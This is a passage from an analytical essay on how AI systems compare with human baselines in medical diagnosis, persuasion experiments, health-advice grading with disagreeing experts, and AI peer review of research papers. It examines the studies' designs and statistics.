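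A full hospital team with enough time should beat the AI because, as with GPQA Diamond, the set includes only cases whose answers experts had already established. Some of those experts may have needed weeks or made several wrong diagnoses first, so their success doesn't show how well a team would do in the time and at the cost that SDBench records.

Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole teams. The score of 36% is a sensible baseline for a remote clinic where one generalist sees every patient and specialists are hard to reach, and the AI's advantage on such hard cases is too large to attribute to the study's design. A teaching hospital would want to know whether MAI-DxO improves on its specialists, but there are no results that show this.

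Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, provides some evidence about senior hospital doctors. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), o1 diagnosed patients at three points between arrival and admission to hospital. Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) diagnosed the same patients, and two others graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

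The AI had its largest advantage at the first assessment, when the least information was available. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two doctors, according to Reason. That put it nine patients ahead of the better doctor. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 4 percentage points behind to 27 ahead, though comparing them patient by patient could be more precise.

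In the same study, o1 listed the right diagnosis for 78% of written case studies, compared with about 30% for doctors. It therefore led by about 48 points on written cases, but by only 12 to 17 on real emergency patients. The two experiments used different patients and different doctors, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the change in o1's lead. o1 was also an old model by the time the study appeared, and a current one would probably lead by more.

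### The dispute with the American Medical Association

In a 2026 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made a much broader claim based on results like these. After surveying hundreds of studies, they concluded that, for the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. According to *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026), they argue that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving rapidly.

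John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to this paper, which his association's own journal published. He told *Wired* that some of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the paper's conclusion. One of the contradicting studies, published in *Nature* in February, found that most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from AI chatbots. Whyte sees potential in the tools but wants a physician to be in charge of the patient's care.

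The objection about simulations matters for Microsoft's study because the Gatekeeper answers questions in clinical language. In one case it reported "orthopnea requiring three pillows". A real patient might have mentioned only sleeping badly, and the doctor would have had to find out that lying flat caused breathlessness. SDBench tests whether a participant asks the right questions, but not whether it can get useful answers from a frightened or confused patient. The *Nature* result is more relevant to that skill than MAI-DxO's 83%.

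The objection is less persuasive on diagnosis itself. The Harvard experiment used real patients' records and blinded graders, and the AI still outperformed the doctors, although by a smaller margin. Emanuel and Khosla's boldest claim is that AI alone beats a doctor who uses AI. The main results of the two *Science* studies can't support that claim, because they compare AI with doctors working without it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it saw its system as a complement to doctors.

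### Ordinary patients

The original SDBench included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The cases came from a journal that chose them for their difficulty and teaching value. A generalist who assumes that a common symptom has a common cause will usually be right in a clinic, but that assumption is a disadvantage on cases like these.

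A system can be excellent on hard cases and still raise mostly false alarms in a clinic. Suppose it flags a rare disease in 90% of the patients who have it and in 5% of those who don't. In a set of difficult cases where half the patients with a certain symptom have the disease, about 95% of the patients it flags would have it. If only 1 in 1,000 clinic patients with the symptom has the disease, then out of 10,000 the system would flag 9 of the 10 who have it and about 500 who don't, so fewer than 2% of the patients it flags would have the disease.

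Unnecessary tests increase the risk of false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy person who takes all ten has about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and each false alarm may lead to further tests. On SDBench, ordering more tests generally went with higher accuracy. Used alone, o3 spent $7,850 per case, more than two and a half times as much as the doctors.

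In 2025, one version of MAI-DxO spent $2,396 per case, about a fifth less than the doctors, and diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly. The AI's lead therefore didn't depend on ordering more tests. But SDBench counts only money, not pain, waiting or the risks of invasive procedures. Its test results may also be unrealistically clear. When a participant orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper, which has access to the diagnosis, makes up a result that fits. In one case, MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones to check for a rare disease, and the made-up results showed the typical signs of that disease.

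The 80% score on emergency cases is more relevant to ordinary practice, but it doesn't show which patients the system misdiagnosed, and a missed heart attack is far worse than a missed sprain. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which introduces a test based on real emergency visits for chest pain, points out that SDBench and similar benchmarks don't report missed time-critical diagnoses separately. A system could score higher than doctors on average and still miss more of these diagnoses.

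Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gave AI models tasks in a realistic electronic health record system. GPT-5.5 scored almost 87% on Microsoft's hard cases with the panel's help, but it completed 46.3% of these tasks, and fewer than a third in all three attempts. Planning treatment was the hardest type of task for the models. These results show that success on hard diagnoses doesn't carry over to the rest of the job, but without a score for doctors on the same tasks, they don't show that doctors would do better.

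Microsoft's next study will test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who agree will talk to the system and also receive their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the researchers will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, where many people have nothing serious. The researchers could then measure false alarms as well as missed diagnoses. A trial would need to let the AI's advice affect care to show whether patients become healthier, as some cancer screening trials have done.

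## Persuasion: an experiment that kept strengthening the human side

While Microsoft strengthened its human baseline once, by letting doctors look things up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) strengthened theirs repeatedly in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They compared AI systems with untrained people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, champion debaters, and finally debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them. The AI was more persuasive than every group. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did.

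*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message. Sceptics could also object that a study's human persuaders were unskilled or had little reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues then designed an experiment to address that objection.

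### How the researchers measured persuasion

The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Together they covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly paired them with a human or an AI for a text chat, without telling them which. The chat ran for up to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

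The persuasive effect is the change in agreement after a persuasive chat minus the change in the control group. If agreement rises from 40 to 54 after a persuasive chat and from 40 to 41 after a neutral one, the effect is 13 points. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

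### Five human baselines

The weakest baseline was 132 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They had no preparation and earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.

To find more talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. They scored these winners on new conversations, so lucky tournament rounds couldn't inflate the baseline the way question selection inflated the one for GPQA's specialists.

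The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, choosing those they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. In each expert group, the most persuasive person won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. The tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who was 60% as persuasive as the AI would earn £9 per conversation.

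| Human group | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | Four days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of issues, 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

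The first four leads use the AI's average over three experiments, while the last uses only the AI's result in the coached debaters' own experiment. Measured the second way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

The human effect doubled from the weakest baseline to the strongest, a gain of 5 points. Choosing talented amateurs accounted for 2.5 of those points, and elite debating experience, research and coaching together accounted for the rest. People would have needed about 4 more points to match the AI. A study with only one human group couldn't have shown how much people could still improve.

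But most of the steps changed several things at once. The debaters differed from the tournament winners in experience, research time and how much say they had over the issues, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. The canvassers earned £140 an hour but did no better than the amateur winners, perhaps because their experience was in fundraising rather than arguing about policy in a text chat.

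A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so the researchers also estimated individual effects. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI's 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which is reasonable when each person has few conversations but could hide someone with exceptional talent. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

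### Training against the winner

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much they had persuaded the other person in each earlier conversation. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

With coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Coaching may have helped a little, but the debaters couldn't match the AI's results by copying its method.

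### Slowing the AI down

Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The second experiment therefore included a restricted AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day:

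new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

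The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval of about ±1.7). The unrestricted AI beat its restricted version by 4.2 points, so the restriction had removed the AI's entire lead over the coached debaters.

The match slightly disadvantaged the AI, because the researchers based its limits on the debaters' messages before coaching made them about ten words longer. The AI's strategy also came from research on unrestricted chats. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might beat the debaters, so the tie doesn't show the most an AI could achieve at human speed.

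### Was it the facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Participants rated the restricted AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only 6 to 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood.

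This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together. The number of claims also can't explain the tie by itself. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims to 4.6. The restricted AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better facts or used them better.

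Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who sees persuasion by facts as good news for human reasonableness rather than "sinister magic". This is reassuring only if the facts are true. In the experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate. False claims counted towards the total as much as true ones.

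### Should speed and length count?

Researchers who build game-playing AI faced this question earlier. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed the AI's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of professional players. With the delay, an aggressive version of the AI won 11 of 12 games against professionals, a balanced version won 5 of 12, and a defensive version won 5 of 10. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), on fairness in contests between people and AI, describes enforced reaction times as a popular solution. The delay makes sense if the aim is to compare fighting skill, because a computer's faster reactions could otherwise decide the match.

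Whether to delay the AI's replies depends on what someone wants to know. A campaign choosing between an AI and trained debaters for text chats would have no reason to make the AI wait 92 seconds, so it needs the unrestricted comparison, in which the AI can use its speed and volume. In that comparison, the AI beats the best-prepared people in the study by about four points.

The restricted comparison helps explain why the AI wins. At the debaters' pace and length, it showed no advantage in choosing arguments or adapting them to the other person. Its much better performance in ordinary chats therefore doesn't show greater competence at constructing arguments. The tie doesn't prove equal skill either, because finding a dozen relevant facts in under a second is arguably a skill in itself, and the debaters may have had strengths the AI lacked.

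Researchers could also equalise the two sides by helping the humans. Each conversation had one human persuader, so the study can't show whether three debaters working together, or one with much more time per reply, could match the unrestricted AI. A team of three would cost more, but it would test whether people can supply as much good material as the AI when typing speed matters less.

Speech might narrow the gap without any artificial limit. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54 words, they could say about 240. An AI speaking aloud couldn't go much faster and still be easy to follow. The restricted result may better predict what would happen on a phone call than the unrestricted one. However, the experiments included no speech, and an AI could still recall facts more quickly.

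### Real donations

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed an unrelated subject. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

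In the results published in June 2026, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

The paper describes the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers the claim overstated because only fractions of a pound were at stake. The experiment also didn't test whether people would sign up for a monthly payment, which is harder than giving away part of an unexpected bonus.

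### Getting someone to listen

Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so neither side had to win their attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening. Linch similarly gives more weight to the apparent lack of large real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability, in the broad sense, somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional.

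*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters and only 1.7% responded. Even if every respondent had moved by 13 points, the average change among all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

This is a good reason to expect small effects from such campaigns, but it gives little reason to think that people would do better. Tadepalli gives no response rate for texts written by humans, and voters may ignore those just as often. A fair comparison of campaigns would include the cost and difficulty of reaching people for both AI and humans. Simon cites an estimate of this kind by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. On those figures, AI is cheaper, but by much less than one would expect from the price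 of generating text.

### How far the result extends

The AI led on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead also varied with people's starting views. Among people who initially disagreed with a proposal more than most participants did (the 25th percentile of agreement), the AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points. At the 75th percentile it led by 3.7, probably in part because people who already agree can't increase their agreement as much. A sample with different starting views could therefore give a noticeably larger or smaller lead.

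All ten issues were British, and the participants were adults fluent in English, recruited online. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how the AI would compare with humans in person, where rapport may matter more, or when the stakes are higher, as in deciding how to vote.

The June paper measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation. Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion can last. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that persisted two months later. That experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether the AI's lead over people also lasts.

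## Health advice and research reviews: experts who disagree on the right answer

The persuasion experiments used listeners' ratings to determine who was more persuasive. Most evaluations of health advice and research ideas have no comparable measure available in time, so evaluators ask experts whether a reply to a worried patient is good or a research idea is worth pursuing. The experts therefore supply both the reference standard and the human baseline. When they disagree, an AI's score can depend on which experts the evaluators asked.

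### HealthBench's physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, for example that a reply should tell the user to seek emergency care, and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks replies against each criterion. To check GPT-4.1's marking, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met 34 "consensus" criteria.

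In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. Physicians answered "yes" 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, and both figures ranged from 55% to 75%.

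Differences in how strict physicians are explain very little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in decisions and the criterion for 15.8%, while neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A different group of similar physicians would therefore probably give AI models much the same average marks, though many individual marks could have gone the other way.

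Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement by treating the whole 81.8% as noise. Their calculation has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad replies. The kappa roughly separates these differences from disagreement, because it approximates the share of variation that two physicians have in common when they judge the same case. If that share is 36% and the criterion accounts for 16 points of it, about 20 points come from both physicians recognising the same differences between replies.

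| Source of variation in the decisions | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician decided | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | about 21% |
| Disagreement over particular cases | about 61% |

Why physicians split on some cases and not others remains mostly unexplained. The medical field, the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply made little difference. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% of cases without any such uncertainty. They split on only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because doctors can agree that a reply should acknowledge that uncertainty. Fuller questions would probably reduce disagreement somewhat, but these differences between cases explained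 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves. That rate could be high. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Psychiatrists with rival standards

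Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute joint training session, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

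The team measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. For all the ratings together, it was 0.269. Averaging the ratings of k experts raises a correlation of ρ to

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With three psychiatrists this gives 0.525. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent agreement, would take nine.

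Adding more psychiatrists wouldn't have settled the dispute over "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explained the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A more lenient colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. The strict psychiatrist said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one only required that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their scores average about 3, which doesn't match either psychiatrist's rule.

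Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and one stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The evidence for this is strong in the ratings of boundaries, where a stated rule fits the scores almost perfectly. It is weaker for the other qualities because the interviews took place after the ratings, and because it is hard to tell a school of thought from a personal habit with only one psychiatrist per philosophy.

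How much such a difference matters depends on how the ratings are used. An expert who scores every reply two points lower than a colleague still ranks AI systems in the same order. But if a developer required a score of at least 3 on boundaries before releasing a system, the lenient psychiatrist would pass every reply and the strict one would fail at least 92% of them.

Disagreement was also relatively high where mistakes could be most dangerous. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. (The team's summary describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, but replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were marginally higher, at 0.602.)

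Shared guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes Misrai and colleagues' audit of 124 urology consultations. An AI auditor raised flags about the consultations, and three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to decide which flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, which on the usual scale means a kappa of 0.4 at most. The AI's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

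### What a faulty answer key does to the scores

Suppose the experts' answer key is right with probability r on yes-or-no items, an AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The AI matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If 85% of the answer key is correct (r = 0.85), a perfect AI scores 85%. An AI that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. The errors in the key lower all three scores and shrink the gaps between them, so a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a 3.5-point difference in score.

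A human's errors may not be independent of the key's, because the human and the panel trained on the same textbooks. In general, the measured score is

1 − (test-taker's error rate) − (key's error rate) + 2 × (share of items both get wrong)

A doctor who is right 90% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| Share of the doctor's mistakes that are also in the key | Doctor's score | AI's score |
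|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent errors) | 78% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 81.5% |

If the answer key contains more than about a third of the doctor's mistakes, the doctor outscores the better AI. In the bottom row, the doctor would also beat a perfect AI by ten points.

The same effect can favour an AI that has learned experts' mistakes from their writing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), who showed that when experts' labels are 70% reproducible, an AI's agreement with them can range from 40% to 100%. The formula gives the same range for an answer key and an AI that are each right 70% of the time. They agree on 40% of items if their mistakes are all on different items, and on every item if they make exactly the same mistakes.

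### Scoring an AI when experts disagree

Evaluators often settle disagreements by adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed item or refer it to someone else. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend it for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an AI-written note kept the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. They would keep the disagreement over whether a note is complete enough, because clinicians can reasonably differ on that. Adjudicating the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries would just mean choosing one of their rules.

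Adjudication can also introduce bias if experts review only the items on which a test-taker and the key differ. The doctor in the bottom row of the table differs from the key on 5% of items and is right on all of them. Perfect adjudicators would correct the key on those items, but they would never see the 10% of items on which the doctor and the key made the same mistake. The doctor's score would rise to 100%, while the more accurate AI would get about 96%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want experts to also review a random sample of the items on which the test-taker and the key agree.

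Another approach gives up the single right answer and compares the AI with the range of expert opinion. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven resident physicians and several language models each suggest three diagnoses for 360 chats between a doctor and a patient. For any two participants, *recall* is the share of chats in which their lists have at least one diagnosis in common. *Precision* is the share of matches among the nine possible pairings of their diagnoses, averaged over the chats. The team then divides the AI's agreement with the experts by the experts' agreement with one another:

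[(1 − H) × best AI–expert + H × average AI–expert] / [(1 − H) × lowest expert–expert + H × average expert–expert]

The result is called RPAD when it uses precision and RRAD when it uses recall. H is a "hardness" setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI's agreement with the experts averages 0.66 and reaches 0.75 with one of them, while the experts' agreement with each other averages 0.60 and falls to 0.45 for one pair. The score is 0.66/0.60 = 1.10 at H = 1 and 0.75/0.45 = 1.67 at H = 0. At H = 0, the lenient setting, a single expert who disagrees with the others can make the test easy to pass. Even so, two of the models scored below 1 on recall. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another.

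A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another medical evaluation in which a panel of AI judges had a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 among clinicians. They think the difference probably reflects the AI judges' greater consistency.

Evaluators can also keep the disagreement in the score itself. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimate how often each judge gives each mark to answers of each true quality. From this they calculate the probability that an answer is good, and the answer earns that probability as its score. For example, imagine that half of all answers are good, that a lenient judge approves 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and that a strict judge approves 60% and 5%. If only the lenient judge approves an answer, it is good with probability

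(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 49%

If only the strict judge approves it, the probability is 67%. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much the ranking of AI systems changed when they removed some judges. Their method gave steadier rankings than majority voting on chatbot answers where the judges were unanimous only 16.6% of the time. On two datasets with more agreement, both methods were perfectly stable, and on a small set of medical summaries majority voting was slightly steadier. The method would probably do little for HealthBench, where physicians barely differ in strictness and 94% of cases have only two judges. It suits the psychiatrists even less, because it assumes that every reply has one true quality, and they dispute that assumption for boundaries.

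Finally, an evaluator can test whether the result changes when an AI takes one expert's place. *STABLEVAL* cites a statistical test for this by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025). The basic idea is to leave out one expert at a time and see whether the AI or the missing expert agrees better with the others. The comparison with the missing expert is essential. For example, Abou Mrad and colleagues report that when an AI judge replaced an expert panel in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons. A second expert panel might also have changed many of those preferences.

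These methods help when experts make different mistakes, and fail when they all make the same ones. Here is how an AI that is right 95% of the time compares with experts who are right 85% of the time:

| What the evaluator uses | Experts err independently | Experts make identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| One expert as the key | AI 81.5%, another expert 74.5% | AI 81.5%, another expert 100% |
| Majority of three experts as the key | AI 89.5%, another expert 80.7% | AI 81.5%, another expert 100% |
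| AI's agreement with experts divided by their own (H = 1) | 1.09 | 0.82 |

Correcting a mistake that all the experts share requires evidence from outside the panel. The developers of one surgical risk calculator knew which of 1.4 million patients had died or suffered complications. Kopanichuk and colleagues had outside evidence for half of their chats, in which the "patient" was acting out a known disease. Such evidence would be very hard to collect for advice to a suicidal stranger.

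### AI reviews of research papers

In peer review, researchers comment on a colleague's paper, usually to help a journal decide whether to publish it. Reviewers often disagree, and journals seldom pay them, so King and Worthington (2026) looked for a stronger human baseline for *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve drafts before submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study covers 134 human reviews of 124 papers, ten of which had two reviews.

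Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews twice, switching their order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI's web-assisted reviews won 132 of 134 comparisons. GPT-5.5's preference changed with the order in the other two, so the human reviews won none. Three former journal editors, who didn't know who had written which review, chose the AI's in 26 of 30 comparisons.

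*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI kept its advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. This suggests that the AI judge wasn't simply preferring AI prose. The editors provide a more independent check. If we treat their 30 judgements as separate, the 95% interval for the AI's win rate is about 70% to 95%, but the true uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors.

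The editors hadn't read the papers, so a confident but false criticism could have impressed them. But false criticisms were less common in the AI reviews. In a separate audit, 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). This audit used the AI reviews written without tools. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also received the full papers.

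*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays further objections. A language model generated the categories GPT-5.5 used to compare the reviews, the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' fields, and few of the papers were qualitative. These are good reasons not to extend the result to every discipline, but they are unlikely to explain a result of 132 to none. Erz uses language models to check drafts and accepts that they are excellent at reviewing papers.

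A more serious limitation is that the judges chose the review that looked more useful, and King and Worthington did not track whether the papers improved. A judge can easily overlook what a review leaves out. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI judges did little better than chance at noticing that a fact was missing from a clinical note. GPT-5.5 could similarly have favored a long, accurate review that missed the one flaw that mattered, although human reviewers miss such flaws too.

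Two smaller studies from 2026 had opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The *BMJ Open* result is more likely due to the choice of AI model, its instructions or the measure of quality than to better human reviewers, since rapidPeer's reviewers had better pay and conditions than journals normally offer and still did worse than AI.

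Measures of quality that reward the number of points raised tend to favour AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that, on papers from the machine learning conference ICLR, a GPT model raised 52% of the human reviewers' combined concerns, while the average human reviewer raised 27% of the other reviewers' concerns. But the model's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns and the human ones 11, and after an adjustment for length their coverage was about equal. Whether to adjust depends on the reader, since an author with months to revise might want all 36 concerns, but an editor with an hour to assess the paper needs only the few that could justify rejecting it.

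There is fairly strong evidence that a current AI is at least as useful as a good human reviewer to an author seeking feedback on a draft. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom Turner discusses, suggested comparing AI with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington used a higher standard, so the AI's lead would probably be larger against Bloom's. The human baseline may be harder to measure in future. Many of rapidPeer's reviews predate ChatGPT, but an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026).

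Deciding what to publish is a different task, and Turner argues that it should remain with an accountable editor. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a Stanford system that scores papers, and the level of agreement between its scores and one person's is similar to that between two people's. But human reviewers agree poorly, so an AI could match that level of agreement and still be a bad judge of which papers matter.

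### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement with TASTE, a benchmark of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team then kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

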